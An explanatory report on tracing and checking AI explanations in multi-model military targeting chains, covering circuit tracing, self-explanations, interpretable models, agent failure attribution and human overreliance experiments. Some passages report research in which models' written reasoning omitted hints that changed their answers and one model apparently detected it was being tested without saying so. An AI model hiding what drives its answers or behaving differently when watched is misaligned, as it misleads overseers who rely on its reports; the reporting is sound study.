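*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for recovering some of those steps. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and one token of output. A token is a word or part of a word, and language models write one at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from the American company Anthropic. In the paper's introductory example, the model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

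1. Researchers train a stand-in for part of the model. One unit in a language model typically responds to several unrelated things, so they train a second network to reproduce the layers' outputs using units that respond to narrower ones, such as mentions of Texas. They call these units features. (They are inside the model, unlike the input features of a radar track.) The stand-in for Haiku has 30 million of them.
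2. A program fits the stand-in to one prompt. It measures where the stand-in's results differ from the original's and adds the differences back as "error nodes". It also fixes the attention pattern, which determines how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. The adjusted stand-in now gives exactly the original output for that prompt.
3. The program calculates how strongly each feature drives each later one. The link from a source s to a target t has the strength A = a × w, where a is the activity of s and w is the weight connecting the two. If a "Dallas" feature had an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a "Texas" feature, it would contribute 3. The contributions to any target simply add up.
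4. The program prunes the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links may remain.
5. A researcher reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, names the feature and groups it with similar ones.
6. The researcher tests the resulting story on the original model by suppressing or boosting a group and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

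For the Dallas prompt, the graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much stronger evidence than a graph that looks right, because they named the groups of features before running the test.

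When Anthropic presented this work in March 2025, it said that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, and that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues reported that a trained person could spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and that the overall picture was usually clear within one to two hours, but validation could take longer. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter.

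Another weakness is that the stand-in model may not work the way the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest stand-in for a small test model without the prompt-specific corrections, its most likely next token matched the original's only half the time. The corrections make the outputs match, but they don't guarantee that the two models reach them in the same way. Because the method also holds the attention pattern fixed, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model moved it. If a model summarising an intercepted message relied on one sentence and ignored the next, the graph might not show why.

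### How far automation has cut the work

Anthropic soon announced free software for applying the method to openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe the software, which handles models with up to 14 billion weights, in *circuit-tracer*. Some earlier methods switched off each active feature in turn and reran the model each time, whereas the newer calculation finds all the links into a feature with one backward pass. Naming and grouping the features remained "highly manual", according to Hanna and colleagues.

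Several groups have since automated that step. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, run a handful of related prompts, record where each feature becomes active and sort the features into groups by fixed rules. This takes 14 to 24 minutes per circuit on one graphics processor, compared with about two hours for an experienced person. They tested the groups by using them to try to change the model's answer from one state capital to another. This worked for 72.8 per cent of 2,450 pairs of states, compared with 0.7 per cent when they intervened on randomly chosen features. The rate fell to 41.7 per cent for questions about the founders of companies and 18.9 per cent for questions about painters. All these success rates count the best result from several combinations of groups and strengths of intervention, so a single attempt would succeed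 less often.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, have another language model do the whole job, describing each feature from five example texts and then sorting the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features. They report that the model produces roughly 13,000 tokens for the small graph and 214,000 for the large one. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, that would take a little over two minutes and about 36 minutes, although running requests in parallel would shorten both. In 97 of 100 questions about capitals, the groups included the correct middle step, such as Texas. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show how the model being explained worked out the answer.

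The automatic labels seem to be about as good as human ones, at least on familiar examples. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave labels to a second language model and asked it to predict which words would activate each group. Its predictions correlated with the true values at 0.77 using the automatic labels and 0.78 using human ones, where 1 is a perfect match. The automatic labels did better for predicting how each group affected the output, at 0.81 against 0.65. Both comparisons used the capitals task, for which researchers had already worked out the circuit by hand. *Circuit Oracle*, also from 2026, lets users ask an AI agent questions about a graph in plain language. On three safety-related tasks, it matched or beat specialised methods that did not use the graph.

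Between March 2025 and August 2026, automation cut the time needed to read a simple graph from an hour or two of skilled work to minutes of computing. That would be fast enough for an analyst with a day to study a planned target, and certainly for an inquiry, but it is far too slow for a missile crew. Other kinds of model can take longer. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in image generators, and on a single data-centre processor each graph took an average of 46 minutes for one model and 23 for another. When its developers switched off parts of the original model one at a time, the graphs predicted the ranking of the effects only moderately well, with median correlations of 0.64 and 0.57.

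Longer texts also take longer to explain, because each graph explains only one token. A 200-word intelligence summary has perhaps 270 tokens. At 14 minutes per token, grouping the features for all of them would take 63 hours on one processor. An investigator would probably trace only the words that mattered, such as "launching" in "launching soon", but would first have to identify them.

### Explanations that a language model writes about itself

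The quickest way to get a reason from a language model is to ask for one. If the model writes 50 words per second, a hundred-word explanation takes two seconds. The model generates the explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing in that process forces the explanation to match the calculation behind the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call these self-explanations highly plausible but "questionably faithful".

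When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59, its explanation of how it got 95 did not match the computation they found inside the model. One path approximated the sum while another computed its last digit, but Claude described the school method of carrying the one.

In other experiments, researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always option A. This bias and a similar one lowered the accuracy of two models by as much as 36 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models that reason in writing before they answer. They added hints to the questions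 and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 per cent.

Those models are old now, and newer ones may fall for such tricks less often. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests of this kind lose their value as models improve, because they can detect only failures. They measured instead how useful an explanation is for predicting what the model will do next. One model judges, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two respects, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

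gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises the accuracy of the predictions from 70 to 80 per cent removes a third of the errors, a gain of 33 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The explanations therefore contain information about how the models decide. They also did better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This result is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Herrewijnen and colleagues' argument that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs.

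Mayne and colleagues also counted the cases in which the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. This happened about 15 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 6 to 9 per cent for the leading commercial ones. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. Its answer was not to swerve, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures, but its answer changed to swerving when the researchers swapped the sexes.

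The two sets of results are compatible, because an explanation can improve predictions on average and still omit the factor that decided a particular case. The tests also use different ideas of faithfulness. "Carrying the one" is a false description of how Claude added 36 and 59, but it would predict the model's answers to other sums very well. Such an explanation could be very useful to an operator who wants to know how a system will behave if the target turns around, but it would mislead an engineer looking for the fault that produced a wrong label.

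A newer method tries to read a model's internal state instead of relying on the model's own explanations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one copy of a model to turn internal activity into text and another to reconstruct the activity from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction should indicate a better description. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions suggested in 16 per cent of cases that the model had detected it was being tested, although its written output never mentioned this. The figure was 26 per cent on a widely used set of coding problems and under 1 per cent in ordinary use.

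This suggests that written explanations leave things out, but it does not show that the suspicion changed what the model did. The descriptions can also be wrong. One mentioned a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the original text, and Anthropic looks for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements. The method is also slow because it writes hundreds of tokens for each internal state it reads. At 300 tokens per state and 100 tokens per second, reading one state for every token of a 270-token summary would take over 13 minutes.

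### Models built to be interpretable

Another approach is to build the explanation into the calculation. In 2020 Pang Wei Koh and colleagues studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people have named and then calculate the label from those concepts alone. On knee X-rays and photographs of birds, these models were about as accurate as ordinary networks. A user could also correct a predicted concept, and the label would update. Such a vehicle classifier might output "tracks: yes, turret: yes, gun barrel: no", and an analyst who could see the barrel would change the last entry.

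Many engineers have assumed that this kind of structure must reduce accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called that assumption a myth in 2019, but her argument was strongest for tables with meaningful columns. Large language models looked like a much harder case, partly because nobody had a list of concepts covering everything people write about. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs had to produce one for Steerling-8B, their interpretable language model. Their software extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and used these to label over a trillion tokens of training text.

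To measure the concept layer's effect on efficiency, they trained models of two types, each with and without the layer, at many sizes spanning a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly less efficient, and this loss stayed about the same as the models grew. The layer accounts for 4 per cent of the weights in Steerling-8B and would account for less than 1 per cent in the largest models. This comparison is a better measure of the layer's effect than Steerling-8B's benchmark shortfall, because some of that shortfall probably comes from its smaller training budget.

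The explanations also improved with model size. Larger models predicted the concepts more accurately, and the concepts accounted for more of each output, leaving a smaller unexplained remainder. If a score of 2.0 consisted of 1.2 from "armoured vehicle", 0.3 from "convoy" and 0.5 from the remainder, the named concepts would leave a quarter of the score unexplained.

Producing such a breakdown takes almost no extra time because the model has already computed the numbers. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training texts related to an output, which could help an investigator find the source of an error. The introduction to the Guide Labs paper criticises training an opaque model first and explaining it afterwards. Julius Adebayo, the paper's last-named author, led the 2018 tests on heat maps.

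The sum can be exact even when the concept names in it are misleading. When Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues examined concept bottleneck models in 2021, they found that the parts of the image behind a concept often did not correspond to that concept. In the vehicle example, "tracks: yes" might depend on churned-up mud. Guide Labs has shown that a built-in explanation need not make a language model much worse, and Koh and colleagues' results suggest the same for some image tasks. Radar tracks and grainy drone video would need separate tests, and somebody would have to create the concept labels.

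### Whether checking takes longer than explaining

For gradient heat maps, checking an explanation takes longer than producing it, but the reverse is true for slow masking methods such as RISE. With the earlier timings, a gradient map takes 0.02 seconds. A deletion test that blanks out the image in 100 steps takes one second, and comparing the result with ten random orders of deletion takes another ten. RISE needs 80 seconds to draw its map, so the same eleven-second check is much quicker.

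The time needed to check a circuit depends on how much checking is enough. Birardi and Paulo's swap tests took 17 hours on eight processors, or about 200 seconds on one processor for each pair of states. A single swap is quicker than grouping the features, which takes 14 to 24 minutes. But one successful swap shows only that the Texas features can be replaced by those of one other state, such as California. Trying all 49 other states would take one processor about 2.7 hours.

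Self-explanations are the quickest to produce, but checking them can take many times longer. Suppose a model recommends a target based on ten facts and its explanation includes two of them. Changing those two facts one at a time takes two runs and shows whether each matters. The explanation could also have left out the influence of any of the other eight, or of a combination of them. Testing those eight singly and in pairs takes 36 runs, for a total of 38. If each run took a second, the check would take 38 seconds, compared with two seconds for the explanation.

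Even then the result could be hard to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models may give the same answer after someone removes the relevant words, because they rely on what they learned in training, and that removing a single comma can change an answer. A model may also give different answers to the same input, so each run might need repeating.

A program can confirm at once that the shares in a built-in explanation add up to the score. Finding out whether a concept's name fits requires people to judge many examples, but they can do that before anyone uses the system. Developers can also spend weeks in advance running randomisation tests for heat maps and prediction tests for self-explanations, then give operators a rate, for instance that about 7 in 100 explanations are misleading. The operator still would not know whether the explanation on the screen was one of them.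 The rate would also apply only to the version of the model tested, so developers who retrain the model every few weeks would have to measure the rate again each time.

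## Why errors are hard to locate in a chain of models

An investigator must know which output to explain before using any of these explanation methods. In a chain of models, the mistake someone notices may have begun several steps earlier.

### One truck through the chain

Suppose a drone films a water tanker, and an analyst later sees it on a screen marked as a probable rocket launcher. Five programs handled the data in between. An object detector labelled the shape. A fusion program attributed the shape, a radar track and a phone signal to one vehicle. A matching program linked the vehicle to an entry in a database of enemy units, a ranking model placed it third among 40 possible targets, and a language model wrote a short summary. To find the error later, someone would have to reconstruct these steps.

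| Step | Example of its output | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | A video frame | The frame as the detector received it, the time, the camera's position and settings |
| Object detector | "Launcher, 0.81" | The model version, the cut-off for reporting an object, the scores of the other labels |
| Track fusion | One vehicle from three signals | Every incoming report with its arrival time, the pairings that the program rejected |
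| Database match | "Artillery unit, last seen 4 km away" | The search, the near misses, a copy of the entry as it stood at that moment |
| Ranking | Third of 40 | The model version, the priorities that staff had set, the data on all 40 |
| Language-model summary | Two sentences | The whole prompt with any documents in it, the model version and settings, the text it wrote |
| Screen | The summary and a small picture | What the analyst could see, what they opened, when they clicked |

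Each step's output is part of the next step's input, so a missing record at any step stops the reconstruction there. The next update may overwrite the database entry. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes up about 670 gigabytes per hour, so a drone would normally compress it before sending it. If the detector runs on the drone, it works from sharper frames than the ground station keeps, and rerunning it on the stored frames could give a different label.

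A chain may also combine different kinds of models. The fictional strike described by Airwars involves image networks, language models, decision trees for the risk score and random forests (large collections of decision trees) for analysing a person's contacts. An investigator who suspected all of them would need several explanation methods.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose that each of the five programs is right 98 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the result is correct only if all five are right. The chain is then right this often:

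0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

If a chain has five programs, each fails independently one time in 50, and any failure makes the final result wrong, then nearly one result in ten is wrong. Someone who sees only the wrong result has no reason to suspect one program more than another, and the chance that a program picked at random failed is about 21 per cent. In 4 per cent of the wrong results, more than one program failed.

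Real errors are rarely independent. Dust over a road might confuse the detector and also leave the fusion program with poor data. But this overlap has a limited effect. If each of the five programs is right 98 per cent of the time, the chain will be right 90 per cent of the time if they never fail on the same items, and 98 per cent if they always do. Requiring all five to be right is probably too strict, since a later step sometimes catches an earlier mistake, but 98 per cent is a generous figure for a detector working with grainy drone video.

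### When several parts share the blame

The calculation treats each program as either right or wrong. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a photo-captioning system whose components often could not be judged that way. A detector listed words for things in the picture, a language model turned the words into 500 possible captions without access to the picture, and a third model, the reranker, chose the best one. For one photograph the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake".

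There was no blender. The detector had listed the word with a score of only 0.57. The language model had then written an implausible sentence, and the reranker had chosen it despite the doubtful word. Better performance by any of the three might have prevented the mistake. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021), which retells the case, concludes that it is hard to blame a single component.

Nushi and colleagues therefore tested repairs by paying people online to correct one component's output, running the rest of the system on the corrected version, and having people judge the new captions. Before any corrections, 57.8 per cent of the captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. Correcting the reranker's choices improved the results by 27 per cent, the detector's lists by 18 per cent, and the language model's captions by 3 per cent. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter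 more than the reranker.

Some repairs made the captions worse. The detector had wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the word, the new caption mentioned a person instead of a bear, because the language model gave a low probability to bears with glasses. So someone who finds a mistake in a chain cannot assume that it caused the bad result, or that correcting it would have prevented one.

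William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether a combination of AI systems could be impossible to explain as a whole. The captioning experiment is partly reassuring because the researchers could measure what each repair did. But they had to run the whole system to do so, and needed people who could recognise a correct output at every step.

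### Entanglement

The teddy bear case is an example of entanglement, where a change to one part alters the behaviour of the others. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". Entanglement exists even inside a single model, because training sets all the weights together. If engineers add or remove one input and retrain, the weights on the other inputs change too.

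In a chain, improving one model can make another's output worse. Suppose the old detector usually gave real launchers a score of about 0.9, and the ranking model learned from its outputs that anything below 0.8 was probably an ordinary truck. Engineers then install a more accurate detector that gives lower scores, about 0.7 for real launchers and 0.2 for trucks. Any test of the new detector on its own would show an improvement. But the ranking model would now place real launchers lower on the list, and an investigator who checked its version history would find no changes.

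Sculley and colleagues also warned of undeclared consumers, which are systems that use a model's output without its developers' knowledge. If the team that maintains the detector doesn't know that the ranking model depends on the detector's scores, the team has no reason to warn anybody about the update.

### Why a rerun may not reproduce the output

Testing a repair requires a system that behaves the same way each time it runs on the same input. Engineers can deal with retrained models and updated databases by carefully storing earlier versions, but language models have a further problem with repeatability that surprised many engineers.

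A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at a setting that should make its output identical every time. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which a large open model was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

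The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is lost because it is too small relative to 10²⁰. A server usually processes requests from many users together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. Its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch size. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then diverge.

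Thinking Machines rewrote the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, ordinary software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests, and the best version of the new software took 42. A military developer could decide that reproducible outputs are worth that delay. To reproduce an output, an investigator would still need the same type of processor and the same software version, since either can affect the rounding.

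The difference between "Queens, New York" and "New York City" is harmless, but small changes in wording matter if a later program reacts to particular words, such as "launching soon" in the Airwars story. If an investigator reran the translation and got "starting soon", the emergency protocol would seem to have started for no reason.

The obvious precaution is to store the text the model wrote. An investigator then needs to rerun the model only to test how a different prompt would have changed its output. This can be done by running each version of the prompt many times and comparing how often the crucial word appears. Asking the model to explain its output afterwards is less helpful because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, its explanations can also vary between runs on the same input.

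### How well programs find the faulty step

Researchers have measured how often software can locate the error in a failed chain, but in web research and coding tasks rather than targeting. The chains are usually teams of AI agents, which are language models that search the web, run code and pass the results to one another. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, whereas an agent can carry on. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the consequences of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later. *TRACE* (2026) includes a test case in which an agent's instructions give a payment limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000. The agent is then expected to ignore two separate signs that a $45,000 invoice needs review. Somebody reading the log would notice the ignored signs before the error in the instructions.

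The first dataset for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 came from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built one. Experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best method the dataset's creators tried found the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent.

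Newer methods do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones, follow suspicious steps forwards and backwards, and then choose the decisive one. In one run, an agent correctly retrieved a table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked one of the films in it, and a third reported that two lists had five films in common when the answer was six. The method correctly picked the second agent's step as the decisive one.

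Such failures occurred naturally. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, contains 12,326 failures that researchers planted. They replayed the start of a successful run exactly, inserted an error and let the run continue. They kept only the cases in which the error turned success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so they know for certain where each failure began. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to find the faulty step from patterns of words and letters. They tested it on these planted errors and on natural failures from TraceElephant, a dataset that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. The table gives only the share of correct steps for this program.

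| Method | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 184 natural (Who&When) | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 natural (TraceElephant) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 natural (TraceElephant) | – | 27.1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 planted (Who&When Pro) | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 planted (Who&When Pro) | – | 90.9% |

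The scores are much higher for planted errors than for natural ones, partly because the planted runs in Duan and colleagues' test average about six steps, compared with 27 for the natural runs. Their program also had far fewer natural failures than planted ones to learn from.

Another reason is that the way researchers plant errors can reveal where they are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a classifier to score each step's written reasoning without access to any other step. It found the planted error in 95 per cent of runs from one system and in every run from another. GPT-4.1, a language model that could read the whole run, found the error in 58.8 per cent of runs from the second system. In that system, the written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error because of how the researchers had planted it. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs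 scored nearly 100 per cent, but their scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points when the researchers added more reasoning after the error.

*CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the task as nearly solved for single-agent runs, but the high scores there may mean little, because both systems in which Xu and Gao found these giveaways have only one agent. The natural failures are a better guide to a real investigation. On those, even the best method in the table misses the exact step almost half the time. It comes within three steps about 72 per cent of the time, which could still save a person a lot of reading.

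*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low scores to the tests. Three experts marked the faulty steps in 289 runs for the study and disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One analyst might fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another would consider that a sensible start. The paper argues that a test that accepts only one answer marks other reasonable answers wrong. That must be part of the explanation, but the best score on Who&When rose from 14 to 53 per cent without any change to the expert labels, so the early methods were also weak.

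Which agent is blamed also depends on how blame is defined. If one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to check it lets it through, Chen and colleagues hold the checker responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until then. In the water tanker example, the analyst who accepted the summary would be responsible under this definition, whereas the detector would be responsible under the Who&When rule.

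All of these methods start from a run already known to have failed. Chen and colleagues' figures in the table also come from tests in which the program had the correct answer to the original task. Without that answer, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30.3 to 26.1 per cent. An analyst with three minutes to approve a target doesn't know the correct answer or whether anything has gone wrong.

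### What a stored record can settle

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a good record helps. Their software copied every request to the language model and every reply, without changing the agents. It stored each step's complete input, output and tool use, along with the system's design and settings. When they removed everything except the outputs, the share of correctly identified steps fell from 30 to 17 per cent, and the share of correctly identified agents fell from 66 to 54 per cent. They judged that in at least 21 per cent of the Who&When cases, which contain only outputs, a developer could not reliably locate the error. Being able to rerun the system from a suspected step raised the share of correctly identified steps, but only to 33 per cent.

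A record should be more useful in the tanker case, because the chain is short and the steps always come in the same order. Once investigators know the vehicle was a tanker, they can compare each stored output with the truth. If the detector's output was "launcher, 0.81", the error started in the detector or the picture. If it was "truck, 0.90", the detector was right and the error came from a later program. Without the stored outputs, investigators have to suspect all five programs equally.

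Some of this information could also help the analyst at the time. For example, the system already has the date of the database entry, so it could show on the screen that the entry is eight months old, which takes a second to read.

Knowing where information came from does not always reveal where it went wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A diagram of which step used which output would look the same with or without the misreading. When Guo and colleagues gave a model such a diagram, its success at finding the faulty step changed by −0.3 to +3.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When they also had the model check whether agents had used their sources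 properly, it gained another 2.4 to 3.4 points on all four datasets.

Checking a misreading against its source is fairly easy when both are in plain English. It is harder with the detector, because its input is a grid of pixels and its output is a label with a score. From a complete record, an investigator could confirm that this version of the detector gave this frame a score of 0.81 for "launcher". The investigator would still have to alter the picture or draw a heat map to find out whether the detector had mistaken the tanker's long cylinder for a launch tube.

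## Experiments on people using AI advice under time pressure

An analyst who sees "launcher, 0.81" and has three minutes to approve the target can accept the label, reject it or look at the video again. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied such choices in experiments, mostly on civilian tasks. They often measure overreliance, which means accepting a machine's wrong advice, and some also vary how much time people have.

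### Logic puzzles with a clock on the screen

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers to prescribe one medicine for each of a series of sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One alien, for example, was thirsty and vomiting, and had bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under its rules, brain fog led to low blood pressure, which together with thirst, bloating and a migraine called for tranquillisers. Vitamins would also have worked, but were second best because their rules covered fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, the second best 0.5 and any other 0.

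A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so anyone who always copied it would average a score of 0.70. It gave an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, as the reason for each recommendation. One group saw the advice along with the puzzle. Another answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third got a random mixture of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice, and a smaller fourth group worked alone.

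To create time pressure, the researchers put two clocks on the screen. One counted down the time left in the shift. The other counted down the recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red at zero, but volunteers could keep going.

In the first experiment, 159 volunteers worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without the clocks. Overreliance on advice shown first rose from 51 to 56 per cent with the clocks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison was weak because volunteers kept working fast without the clocks if they had already done a shift under pressure, while those who began without clocks took their time in that first shift. Swaroop and colleagues think the volunteers had learned a quick way of doing the puzzles under pressure and kept using it. Ordinary practice could also explain some of the extra speed.

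The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 volunteers a single 20-minute shift, with or without clocks. In the table, overreliance is the share of second-best or wrong recommendations that matched the volunteer's final answer.

| Advice | Clocks | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| None | yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
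| Shown first | no | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Shown first | yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Shown after own answer | no | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Shown after own answer | yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | no | 0.73 | 76 | 50% |
| Mixture | yes | 0.73 | 54 | 44% |

Without clocks, the three ways of giving advice did not differ significantly on any measure. With clocks, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two advised groups and overrelied on it more, but all three groups scored similarly.

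At these averages, a volunteer working against the clock would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with advice shown first and about 22 with advice shown second. The total scores would be about 22 and 17. But with advice shown first, the volunteer would also follow about seven faulty recommendations instead of four. Whether the higher score is worth the extra mistakes depends on how much harm a mistake does. A wrong medicine in this game scores nothing, but a missile crew that trusts a wrong label may kill two of its own side's airmen.

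The measure of overreliance is a little crude because it also counts volunteers who reached the AI's wrong answer on their own. People made more mistakes under time limits even when they had no AI to copy, so some of the rise from 41 to 59 per cent may be coincidental matches.

People who overrelied on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues divided the volunteers in half by their rate of overreliance. The half that overrelied less scored better than both the AI alone and people working alone. The other half did no better than the AI when under time pressure. In the group that received a mixture of advice, making overreliers answer hard puzzles before seeing the AI's advice raised their accuracy under time pressure from 55 to 70 per cent. Those who overrelied less were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the advice first.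 This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that one display may not suit a whole crew. Personality questionnaires hardly predicted who would overrely, so a commander would have to find out by watching people work.

### Pressure before and after a first judgement

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, looked separately at the time people had to study a problem before giving a first answer and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of shortening the study time depended on the task. Shortening the time to reconsider usually made people rely on the AI less, and overall they tended to keep their first answer.

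These results fit the alien puzzles if time pressure favours whichever answer a person has first. Psychologists call this anchoring. People start from an initial value and adjust away from it, but stop too soon when they are short of time. The starting point is the AI's label if it is already on the screen, or the person's own answer if they have already committed to one. The fit is not perfect, because volunteers who answered the alien puzzles first also overrelied on the AI slightly more under time pressure, but they were short of time in both periods.

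More time should then help people move away from bad advice. Rastogi and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) by giving online workers different amounts of time to predict students' performance with an AI's help. With more time, people relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's prediction.

Asking people for a first judgement added 14 seconds per case in the alien puzzles under time pressure. An analyst with 14 minutes per target would have ample time for this, but it would take up nearly a quarter of a missile crew's one minute. The crew may also have no independent information to judge from, since the speed, heading and symbol on the screen all come from the same system.

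In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Haduong and Smith combined time limits and financial incentives with different kinds of explanation. Some combinations improved how people used the AI's advice, and others made it worse.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the help of a real neural network. The network was accurate on only about half of the images. It marked the cells it had detected and showed a typical example of each kind. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

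The researchers measured reliance by how far each expert's estimate moved towards the AI's. If an expert estimated 20 per cent alone, the AI's figure was 40 and the expert's final estimate was 30, reliance was 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But pathologists often need to know only whether a sample is above or below 25 per cent, the minimum for a certain DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (7 per cent), experts who had been on the right side of that threshold alone followed the AI to the wrong side. Correct advice moved experts from the wrong side to the right side in only 29. So a tool can improve average accuracy and still cause slightly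 more errors than it corrects in yes-or-no decisions.

These reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, with 19 in each condition. They seemed to be worse with the countdown, where the average error was 28 points, compared with 19 points without it, but this is weak evidence because the individual errors varied widely. Some of the reversals may also have had little to do with the AI. The experts had made their first estimates weeks earlier, and a person who judges a borderline image twice will sometimes reach opposite conclusions. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without advice, which would have shown how often this happens.

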